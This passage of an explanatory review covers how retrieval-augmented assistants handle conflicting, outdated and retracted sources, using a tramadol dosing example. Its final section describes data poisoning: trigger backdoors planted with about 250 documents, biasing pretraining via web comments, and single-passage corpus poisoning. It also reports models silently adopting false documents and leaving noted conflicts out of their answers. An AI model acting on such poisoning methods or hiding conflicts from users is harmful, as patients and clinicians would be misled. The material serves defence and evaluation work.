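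An unfaithful citation also fails to explain the system's behaviour. If a hospital corrects a guideline that its assistant cited for a wrong dose, the assistant may still repeat that dose from memory and cite the corrected guideline. The change-the-source test would reveal this before anyone relied on the correction.

### When the source and the model's memory disagree

Knowledge conflict occurs when a retrieved passage contradicts what a model would have answered from memory. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) studied this by applying the change-the-source test to thousands of passages. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. They then changed the answers in the supporting passages by different amounts and recorded whether six models followed the passage or kept their earlier answer.

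| Model | Followed a false passage when its own answer was right | Kept its own wrong answer when the passage was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

All six models were far more likely to accept a false passage than to reject a true one. They followed passages less often when the false value was further from their own answer, and more often when they were unsure of that answer.

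One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. Given the correct passage, it answered 30 mg. When the passage gave 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg, but when the passage gave 45 mg, it answered 45 mg. The model accepted a plausible wrong dose but not an absurd one, and a busy reader is also more likely to miss the plausible error.

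Newer models still follow the passages they are given, even false ones. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered in line with the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5.

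These rates overstate how often models abandon a correct answer they could have given from memory. Many of the questions were about obscure subjects, so the models may not have had such an answer. A person who supplies a sentence and then asks about it may also want an answer based on that sentence. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false sentence only 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. Much of the deference therefore depends on how the model interprets its task.

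Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, avoided the problem of obscure questions by using only questions that all five of their models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, could reliably answer without help. They then gave the models a realistic document arguing for a wrong answer. On the study's own questions and one of two existing tests, the models chose the document's answer more often than not. They did not do so on the other test, which had more blatant errors. Only about a third of responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model knew.

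When the models failed, they usually followed the false document without comment, which the researchers call silent adoption. Gemini and the two open-weight models sometimes noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. In more realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet, GPT-5.4 tended to complete the task and correct the error, while Sonnet 5 refused more often. Either response is better for the reader than a leaflet that confidently gives the wrong dose.

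Models can also fail to use a passage when they should. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a 2026 account of a keynote, reports that context was least likely to change models' answers about facts that are disputed or change over time. This is a problem for retrieval, because one of the best reasons to look up a fact is that it has changed.

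Some simple arithmetic shows why no fixed rule is safe. Suppose a model's memory is right on 80% of questions, the retrieved passage is right on 95%, and their errors are independent. Always trusting the passage gives 5% wrong answers, including 4% where the model knew better:

0.80 × 0.05 = 4%

Always trusting memory gives a wrong answer 20% of the time. But if the passages came from a poor corpus and were right only 70% of the time, memory would be safer.

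A system that reports every disagreement does better than either rule. With the original numbers, it would send about 23% of questions to a person because exactly one of the two sources is right:

(0.80 × 0.05) + (0.20 × 0.95) = 23%

A wrong answer would go unreported only if memory and the passage were both wrong in the same way. If their errors were independent, this would happen on at most 1% of questions (0.20 × 0.05). The real figure would be higher, because a model may have learned its mistake from the same text that the retriever finds. Reviewing nearly a quarter of all answers would also be expensive. Still, a system that settles conflicts without reporting them discards information that could expose many errors.

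### When the passages do not contain the answer

Retrieved passages sometimes fail to answer the question without contradicting the model. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for this, which counts the retrieved text as sufficient if someone could construct a plausible, definitive answer to the question from it. The test doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance, so a system can apply it while running.

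For the patient with poor kidney function, section 2.1 of the tramadol label should fail the test and section 2.3 should pass. An outdated label with the wrong kidney limit would also pass, because the test checks only whether the text answers the question, not whether the answer is true. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgements matched human judgements on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

Retrieved text made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without it and 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Many of the additional answers were correct, but when the text was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text may make a model more confident.

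When the text was insufficient, the strongest models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly, by drawing on memory, guessing or piecing together partial information. Abstaining every time the text is insufficient would lose those correct answers. The researchers instead combined the sufficiency test with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and withheld an answer when the combined score fell below a threshold. In the best cases, this raised the share of correct answers among the questions the system answered by 2 to 10 percentage points.

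When the text does not support an answer, a pharmacist cannot quickly tell whether the answer is correct. A hospital therefore has good reason to withhold such answers, or at least to label them as coming from memory.

### Answering first and checking afterwards

A model can also answer from memory first, and software can look for sources afterwards. Gao and colleagues tried a basic version of this in 2023. ChatGPT wrote an answer without documents, then a retriever attached the most similar passage to each sentence. The answers were almost as accurate as those written with passages in the prompt (38.3 against 40.4 on their measure), but citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6%.

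That method found a similar passage for each sentence without checking whether the passage supported it, and it never changed the answer. A better system checks each claim and corrects or deletes those that fail. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes such a method, which splits a medical answer into individual facts and traces each one to a source. In *MedCite*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) combine several rounds of retrieval and citation, and report better citation precision and recall than strong alternatives.

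Wallat and colleagues regard citations added after an answer is written as unfaithful by design, because the source cannot have influenced the answer. This is true if software only attaches links, but if it also removes claims that fail a check against the source, the source does affect which claims stay in the final answer. The 200 mg limit may have come from the model's memory, but the pharmacist sees it only because it matched the label. The check explains why the system kept the claim, but not how the model first produced it.

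The check depends on what its search finds. A search based on the sentence "The maximum is 400 mg a day" will probably find the passage that gives the general ceiling, and the checker will approve the sentence. To catch the error, the checker needs the original question, including the patient's clearance, and must search for exceptions as well as support. Otherwise it can confirm every sentence in an answer that omits the kidney limit.

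## How each design goes out of date

An out-of-date source can support a claim and still mislead. Suppose the tramadol limit for patients with poor kidney function fell from 200 mg to 150 mg a day. An old copy of the label would still support "200 mg". Case law changes too. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a decision that had made courts defer to federal agencies for four decades. A system that misses either change does not meet the first half of premise 4, that sources are current.

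### When the model answers from memory

A model cannot have learned about a change made after its training cutoff. A later cutoff only partly fixes this, because the training text still contains the old statements alongside the new ones. If that text gave the old tramadol limit 1,000 times and the new one 50 times, a model that simply matched those frequencies would give the old limit about 95% of the time (1,000 / 1,050). Dates and phrases such as "revised label" can help the model tell the two apart, but many texts contain neither.

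In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines that had changed. Each offered the current recommendation, an outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time. Its wrong answers were mostly outdated recommendations, which it chose 15.1% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the other two wrong answers combined.

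Accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that training text cites older guidelines more often. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) found a similar decline in eight models, whose average scores on medical questions were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before. Kim and colleagues also cite a 2025 evaluation in which six leading models consistently did badly on questions about newly approved drugs.

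In law, a small amendment can reverse an answer. Until January 2025, a German tenant who objected to an eviction notice had to send a signed letter, but an email is now enough. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, asked two models 115 questions that depended on amendments made after November 2024, later than either model's training cutoff. The models answered from memory, with web search, or with a retrieval system that took the date from the question and searched only the provisions in force on that date.

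| | Memory | Web search | Statutes filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusion, GPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Correct conclusion, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 87% |
| Fully correct reasoning, GPT-5.1 | 0% | 3% | 50% |
| Fully correct reasoning, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0% | 17% | 51% |

Many questions had yes-or-no answers, so GPT-5.1 could reach the right conclusion 40% of the time without ever giving fully correct reasoning. When asked to answer from memory, it never declined, while Claude declined 22 times.

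Courts often apply the law that was in force when the events happened, which may not be the newest law. Prior and colleagues also asked newer models about older events, such as a blood test that German police ordered in March 2017, five months before an amendment let them do so without a judge. With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points lower on a 0-to-1 scale for events before late 2014 than for later ones.

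### Retraining, fine-tuning and editing

Retraining a model on newer text is expensive, and the old statements stay in the training data unless someone removes them. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of examples, costs less but can cause "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of earlier abilities. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) warns that a model update can also silently change behaviour that an operator has already checked.

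Knowledge editing is more targeted, since methods such as ROME and MEMIT locate and change the weights that store an association. But *Co-LMLM* (2026) notes that changing or removing specific facts often reduces a model's general ability. Complete deletion is also hard, and *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier studies tended to find traces of the deleted material.

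An edit may also leave some answers that depend on the fact unchanged. A model's recall depends on how the question is worded, so a model edited to answer "150 mg" to a direct question might still use 200 mg when planning treatment from a long case description. Anyone who edits a dose therefore has to test related questions, as well as unrelated ones whose answers should not change. A hospital that rents a model from a developer usually can't edit the weights.

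### Why replacing a document is not enough

A hospital can replace a label in its own corpus within minutes, without training anything. But the old limit may remain in a second copy of the label, a ward protocol or a training handout, and ranking passages by similarity does little to favor the new version. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from "30 days" to "60 days", where both versions are almost equally similar to the question. It reports that VersionRAG, which tracks how documents change between versions, answered 90% of test questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

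Splitting documents into passages can leave the model unable to tell that a passage is out of date. A label's revision date may appear only on its first page, so the model gets the passage with the kidney limit but not the date. If the search misses the new passage, the model may answer from memory with the old limit.

Ranking newer documents higher helps only up to a point. Prior and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers put made-up dates on passages. Models that reorder search results promoted the passages with later dates, even though their content was unchanged. A recent blog post could therefore outrank an older label that is still in force.

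On the open web, nobody can remove all the old copies. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) found that a third of the answers in a legal question-and-answer collection cite a law that is no longer in force, though some of those laws were still valid when the answers appeared. Guan and colleagues found that search tools did not reliably help with current guidelines. GPT-5's accuracy rose by 5.6 points with one set of tools and fell by 3.2 with another. In one failure, the system found the right guideline but also fetched web pages that may have conflicted with it.

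### When old and new passages are mixed

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, tested this on a large scale with facts that had changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. Their search index held both old and new versions of the articles. To help the models use the current version, they made the search favour recent documents, included the current date and each document's date in the prompt, and told the models to prefer the latest information.

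A right answer scored 1, an admission of uncertainty 0 and a wrong answer −1. The best of three models, Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 51.7% of the maximum. Even when the search found the current passage, adding an outdated one reduced performance by at least 20%. Models scored worse with only an outdated passage than with no relevant passage, because in the latter case they tended to admit that they were unsure.

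Those models date from 2024, but a much newer one has a similar weakness. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, then gave models a genuine document that had been correct before the reversal. A single outdated document made GPT-5.5 abandon 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right without one. The test is harsher than ordinary use, where a search might also return the current guidance.

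When the prompt didn't tell the models to trust the document, outdated evidence overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt told them to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Many retrieval systems give a similar instruction to keep answers grounded in the retrieved documents, which could make an outdated corpus more dangerous.

Ahmed and colleagues also found a promising remedy, which is to state in the prompt when the old guidance stopped applying. They gave models the same old document and a question dated either before or after the guidance expired. The dates alone changed the answers only modestly. When the prompt also stated the expiry date, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in at least 47. Smaller models improved less. If a hospital needs to keep an old label, it could therefore attach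 an explicit note, such as "replaced on 3 March", to every passage from it.

Even a model that notices a revision may apply only part of it. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of 1,709 revisions and gave a clinically correct recommendation for 91.6%, but fully incorporated only 77.9%. For example, a model might lower the tramadol dose but leave out which patients the new limit applies to.

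Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers from a small model, Qwen3-4B. They judged that 144 did not fully incorporate the revision, but that only 61 of those were clinically incorrect. Telling the model to prioritise the updated evidence reduced the share of answers that kept outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but did not significantly increase the share that fully incorporated the revision.

### Retracted papers

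Journals retract papers whose findings are unreliable, for example because the data were fabricated. Copies without a retraction notice may stay in circulation, and a system that retrieves one can quote it accurately with no sign that the paper was retracted.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested the free versions of nine AI tools on 15 retracted papers in mid-2025. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether and why it had been retracted. ChatGPT 5 did best, handling all five tasks correctly for 8 papers. Three tools built for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not handle all five correctly for any paper. The researchers suggest that static databases may be the cause, but they could not confirm this.

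In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek which study had reached each paper's conclusion. A correct answer therefore had to name the retracted paper and mention the retraction. ChatGPT based 74 answers on retracted papers but left out the retraction in more than a third of them. DeepSeek almost never used the retracted papers, but it invented references in 82 of 93 answers.

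Models also fail to use what training may have taught them about retractions. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) gave three models the text of 161 high-profile papers, all retracted before October 2023. The models identified only 12% to 18% as retracted. They often explained that the text did not mention a retraction, which suggests that they relied on the text alone and not on memory.

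### Overruled cases and citators

A citation to *Chevron* can link to the real opinion and quote it accurately, but a reader can't tell from the 1984 text that the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. Lawyers find that out with a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions treat a case. The main US citators are Shepard's on LexisNexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law.

Citator companies employ editors who read later decisions and label how they treat earlier ones. An earlier case is "overruled" if a court has rejected it as a precedent, "criticized" if a court has found fault with its reasoning, and "distinguished" if a court has found that it doesn't apply because the facts differ. Coloured flags warn lawyers about negative treatment. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a project whose team decided against searching all case law because, without these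 labels, the results seemed too unreliable for defence lawyers.

Citators also make mistakes. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, cite studies from 2000 and 2018 in which the main services missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments. They then tested language models on the same labelling task, using 239 examples from the 2018 study. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model when the labels were five broad categories, was right 79.1% of the time. It missed 9 of the 30 examples in which a case had lost its authority, even though the researchers had already picked out the relevant paragraphs. Newer models may do better.

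A gap in a citator could also mislead a model that checks citations. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) studied a similar problem with internet technical standards, which often replace one another. Models checked answers that cited a replaced standard, and were given the titles, dates and summaries of both that standard and its replacement. In 24 cases, the researchers also gave them a record that was missing the entry for the replacement and so wrongly listed the old standard as in force.

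| Checker | Errors caught without the record (of 24) | Errors caught with the incomplete record (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

When the record was correct, the models caught almost every error, but a simple lookup would have done the same. Warning the models that the record might be incomplete led all of them except Gemma to catch most of the errors they had stopped catching, but it also brought back false alarms.

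### Keeping facts outside the weights

A model that never memorised the old limit could not fall back on it. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes an attempt to build such models. GPT-4o marks the facts in sample texts, and a smaller model learns from these examples to mark facts throughout the training text. The facts go into a database, and the language model learns during training to look them up. Updating a fact then means changing a database entry.

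These models were more factually precise than ordinary ones, with no loss of general language understanding. They also lost facts that the researchers deleted while keeping their other abilities. *Co-LMLM* describes a later version that stores facts in a more flexible index, with no fixed format for entries.

One drawback is having to process the entire training text to find the facts. The original method also focuses on simple facts about named things. A dose limit that depends on kidney function and comes with a minimum interval between doses is harder to store as a single fact. These models may also be of little use when the database is unavailable, just as the knowledgeless models described earlier were of little use without documents.

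Some facts may still end up in the weights. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* tests for this by deleting facts from the database, then separately measuring how much the model's answers still rely on its weights and on retrieval.

### How to test whether an update has taken effect

Suppose a hospital has just replaced the tramadol label and wants to know whether its assistant now uses the 150 mg limit. It could run these checks:

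1. Sort the existing test questions by whether their answers should change. *NitiBench+* (2026), a set of Thai legal questions, does this by marking the law behind each question as unchanged, amended or repealed.
2. Search the corpus directly for "200 mg" and similar phrases, and remove or label every outdated copy. Then confirm that ordinary questions retrieve the new passage.
3. Ask each question with no documents, with only the old label, with only the new label and with both. Zeng and colleagues compared similar conditions, but never supplied the new guidance without the old recommendation. If the model answers "200 mg" without documents, a failed search could bring the old limit back.
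4. Ask in several ways, including realistic case descriptions, and check every part of the revision. An answer that mentions the new label but omits which patients it covers should fail.
5. Include questions for which the old answer is still right, such as what the limit was last year. Shah and colleagues used questions like these to detect models that object to any old document without comparing dates.
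6. Temporarily remove the new label from a test copy of the system. The assistant should then say that it cannot find the limit. If it still answers "150 mg", the figure is coming from another document or from memory.

A handful of correct answers proves little. If an assistant fails 10% of the time, independently on each question, its chance of passing 30 in a row is:

0.9^30 ≈ 4%

Thirty passes in a row are reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300, and more if many of the questions are nearly identical. The hospital should repeat the tests whenever the model, the prompt or the search system changes, since any of these changes could bring the old limit back.

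## Poisoned training data and poisoned sources

An outdated label misleads by accident, but people can also plant false material on purpose, which security researchers call poisoning. Someone who wanted an assistant to give the wrong tramadol limit could place false statements where a developer will collect training text, or in a corpus that the assistant will search. Only the second violates premise 4, which requires that nobody has corrupted the sources. But the first creates an equivalent weakness in a system that answers from memory, so a fair comparison has to cover both.

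### Who can get text into training data

Much training text comes from the public web, where anyone can write. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a stranger's comment on a web page would end up in a training set. They simulated the process using pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, rather than posting on live sites.

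About 3.4% of the pages had comment sections. The software that turns web pages into plain text kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that remove low-quality text:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

Roughly one page in 750 would therefore carry a planted comment into the training data. That is still more pages than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, the open training set whose filters the researchers used. Companies' private filters may catch more of these comments. An attacker also can't choose which comments get through or when a developer will next train a model.

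### How much false text it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents must be in the training data for an attack to work. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with random text into the training data.

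With 250 poisoned documents in their training text, models of every size produced gibberish when the trigger appeared and normal text otherwise. The attack failed when only 100 were used. It worked about as well on the largest models as on the smallest, even though the largest were trained on over 20 times as much clean text and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, which would have made large models harder to poison.

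In this result, the models learned to produce gibberish when they saw a trigger, not to believe something false. A pharmacist would notice gibberish, and an ordinary question would not contain the trigger. A wrong dose in reply to ordinary questions would be far more dangerous, but teaching a model one seems to take more text. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents before they adopted a false fact, and implausible facts took more. That study fine-tuned models that were already trained, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. One likely reason for the difference is that no other text contradicts an invented trigger, while every document that gives the right dose contradicts a false one. If so, facts that few texts mention, such as tramadol's kidney limit, may be easier to poison than well-known ones.

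At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into a training set, and on 1.5 to 7.7 million pages to get in 2,000 to 10,000. Anthropic writes in its summary of the 250-document study that access to the training data has always limited attackers more than the number of documents they need.

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar trigger, but they did not test whether triggers survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that a gibberish trigger survived that step when only 0.001% of the training text was poisoned. The same study also biased models towards one product or claim without any trigger, so the bias reached every user who asked.

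Graf and colleagues planted similar preferences, such as favoring one aircraft maker over another. After instruction training, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest kept less than 15%. This is encouraging, but their largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters.

### Why standard tests miss the harm

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study of medical misinformation, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular open training set, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where members of the team work. Replacing 0.001% of the training data with misinformation increased harmful completions by 4.8%, Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. The poisoned models' scores on standard medical benchmarks did not change.

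A benchmark averages results over many questions, and few of them may be about the poisoned subject. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a more extreme experiment in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on either normal or harmful advice about real patients' notes, then gave it licensing-exam questions from MedQA.

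| Fine-tuning data | Harmful behaviour | MedQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal vaccine advice | Failed to recommend a vaccine in 0.5% of cases | 81.9% |
| Advice against vaccines | Failed to recommend a vaccine in 79.6% of cases | 78.9% |
| Normal prescribing | Suggested a dangerous drug combination in 0.5% of cases | 80.8% |
| Dangerous prescribing | Suggested a dangerous drug combination in 60.2% of cases | 80.2% |

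A hospital that judged only by exam scores could easily approve the model that prescribes dangerous drug combinations. The researchers controlled the fine-tuning data, and the attack needed many harmful examples, so the study is better evidence that benchmarks are weak than that poisoning is easy.

Asking a model about the facts that matter most can still give false reassurance. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They then questioned the models directly and had them play a game in which a fixed rule used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick a capital from eight cities.

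When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. In the game, they chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true statements. More worryingly, a model could favour the true capital when asked directly and still choose the false one in the game. After less false training, one model switched from the true capital to the false one in 18 games, and in 12 of those it still favoured the true capital when asked directly. An assistant might likewise state tramadol's 200 mg limit correctly when asked for it, but exceed it in a treatment plan.

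A poisoned model can be wrong without seeming unsure. *Layer of Truth* (2025) found that repeated falsehoods shifted probability from the right answer to the wrong one without making the model more uncertain overall, so a router that relies on confidence would miss many of these errors.

Alber and colleagues proposed screening the model's output instead, by comparing its medical claims with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. The screen had a recall of 91.9% and a precision of 81.3%, according to Artsi and colleagues. For every 100 harmful outputs, it would therefore catch about 92 and wrongly flag about 21 harmless ones.

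False alarms would be a bigger problem in a hospital, where harmful outputs are presumably rarer than in the test. If the test contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the screen wrongly flags 21% of harmless ones. At that rate, if 10 of 1,000 outputs were harmful, it would catch about 9 and raise roughly 200 false alarms. The screen also protects a model's memory by looking facts up in an outside source, so it works only if that source is clean.

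### Poisoning a retrieval corpus

An attacker who can add a false passage to a corpus can affect answers as soon as the system indexes the passage, without waiting for a developer to train a model. PoisonedRAG, an early demonstration from 2024, planted passages that made a system give the attacker's chosen wrong answer to a chosen question.

Newer attacks can work with a single poisoned document per question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one such attack on four models with up to 8 billion weights, using 100 questions from each of three standard sets.

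| Question set | Genuine passages in the corpus | Planted passages | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 100 | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 100 | 74–80% |
| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 100 | 61–63% |

The attack succeeded most often in a corpus where nearly half the passages were false. The full collections contain between 2.7 and 8.8 million documents, so a planted passage would normally compete with many more documents. The attack still succeeded on over 60% of questions when only about 1% of the passages were false. Lu and colleagues did not test any defences. Larger models may resist better, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 have also relied on false documents in other tests.

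Researchers have studied defences less than attacks. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 studies published up to April 2026. Of the 64 that mainly described attacks, 42 covered attacks that plant material before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 studies of defences focused on protecting the corpus itself. These counts don't measure how often attacks happen, but they suggest that a hospital will find few tested tools for keeping its corpus clean.

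### Curated collections and the open web

The retrieval experiments assume that the attacker can add documents. How realistic this is depends on the corpus. To add one to a hospital's own collection, the attacker would need to be an employee or supplier, or to compromise an account or an automatic import. On the open web, anyone can publish a page and try to get a search engine to rank it highly.

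In November 2020, Amazon opened an inquiry after its Alexa assistant gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers drawn from misleading websites, as Tian and Rizoiu recount. The incident shows that an assistant can repeat false claims from the web, but not that anyone published them for Alexa to repeat. People do have reasons to plant false claims deliberately. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* notes that companies would profit if chatbots recommended their products, and that others may want to shift public opinion.

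Material written for people can have the same effect. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. 183 people had faced legal action, but police had charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on either the false posts, corrected versions or neutral text, then asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires.

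Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, compared with 3 of 36 from models trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 from models trained on neutral text. Some models repeated the arson story without the number, so searching their answers for "183" would have missed it.

A curated collection keeps out most such material, but it inherits its publishers' mistakes, such as the fake references and retracted papers described earlier.

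### Allowlists, provenance checks and anomaly filters

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists several defences against false or malicious retrieved content, including source allowlists, provenance labels and filters. An allowlist limits the system to approved sources, such as the websites of drug regulators. This excludes most of the open web, including any correct information found only there.

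Allowlists are vulnerable because they usually approve a whole site rather than the author of each paragraph. Graf and colleagues found that text extraction keeps most comments, so a retriever could present a stranger's comment as part of an approved page. It is safer to approve particular documents, or to strip out everything the publisher didn't write.

Provenance checks show where a document came from and whether anyone has changed it since. For example, software can compare the hospital's copy of the tramadol label with the regulator's. Such checks would expose an altered dose, but not a false study published in a real journal, or a document added by someone with permission to approve it.

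Anomaly filters flag text that seems unnatural or matches a likely question suspiciously well. They can catch crude attacks, but Xu and colleagues warn that fluent passages resembling the rest of the corpus are much harder to detect. A label that gives "300 mg" reads just as naturally as one that gives "200 mg". Filters that inspect each passage alone can also miss a falsehood spread across several, though Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *InceptionRAG* that isolating the documents from one another largely prevented this.

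### Letting the passages vote

A system can also answer the question from each retrieved passage separately and then combine the answers. RobustRAG, a well-known version of this defence, assumes that an attacker controls only a limited number of the retrieved passages.

In the simplest version, each passage casts one vote and the most common answer wins. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages, of which *p* are planted and all give the same wrong answer. Of the 10 − *p* genuine passages, a share *s* contain the right answer and the rest cast no vote. The planted answer wins when:

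p > s × (10 − p)

| Share of genuine passages with the right answer | Planted passages needed to win | Resulting vote (wrong to right) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 6 to 4 |
| 50% | 4 | 4 to 3 |
| 22% | 2 | 2 to 1.8 on average |

The last row uses the share of relevant passages that Kim and colleagues found in their medical study. With retrieval that poor, two planted passages out of ten could be enough. Voting therefore works best when the retriever is good and many sources cover the same fact. When only one genuine document gives the answer, one planted passage can force a tie.

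A stricter rule would require at least six votes before the system answers. Five planted passages could then never win alone, but they could still block the right answer by leaving only five votes for it. The system would also abstain whenever fewer than six passages contained the answer, which would happen almost every time at the 22% rate.

The votes also have to come from independent sources. A system should count each publisher only once, because otherwise someone who controls six websites could cast six votes. This does not help if several honest publishers have copied the same false claim.

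Voting can cause errors even when nobody has planted false passages. For a patient with poor kidney function, it picks the wrong dose if eight passages give tramadol's general maximum of 400 mg and only one gives the 200 mg limit for such patients. Voting also fails when the answer depends on combining two passages, because each passage is read in isolation. For a drug dose, a hospital would do better to give the official label priority and treat disagreement among other sources as a reason to check.

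### Finding and removing poison

The table compares the two designs, with separate columns for curated and open corpora.

| | Training data | Curated corpus | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can insert material | Anyone who publishes online, but few attempts get through | Staff, suppliers or an intruder | Anyone |
| Amount needed | About 250 documents for a nonsense trigger; probably thousands for a false belief | Sometimes one passage per question | Sometimes one page, if it ranks highly |
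| When it takes effect | After the next training run | After the next index update | Once search finds the page |
| How to find it | Test the model's behaviour, with no document to point to | Search and compare documents | Inspect the pages behind an answer |
| How to remove it | Retrain, or try a partial repair | Delete the passage and its copies | Block the page or site |

Repairing a poisoned model is much harder than deleting a poisoned document. Graf and colleagues note that removing poison introduced during a model's initial training may require retraining it from scratch. Less extensive repairs can leave damage behind. When Tian and Rizoiu trained poisoned models on the true facts, the models' direct answers recovered, but the decisions that depended on those facts did not.

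Yang and colleagues noticed that harmful fine-tuning produced unusually large changes in a model's weights, so they tried shrinking them. An attack that made the model order unnecessary X-rays then succeeded 72% of the time, down from 100%, but the method worked less well against other attacks.

Slow detection makes the problem worse. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) estimate that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to notice a poisoned AI system, and sometimes years. These estimates come from hypothetical scenarios, not recorded attacks. They also warn that a poisoned model from one supplier could affect 50 to 200 institutions at once, while a false document in one hospital's private corpus affects only that hospital.

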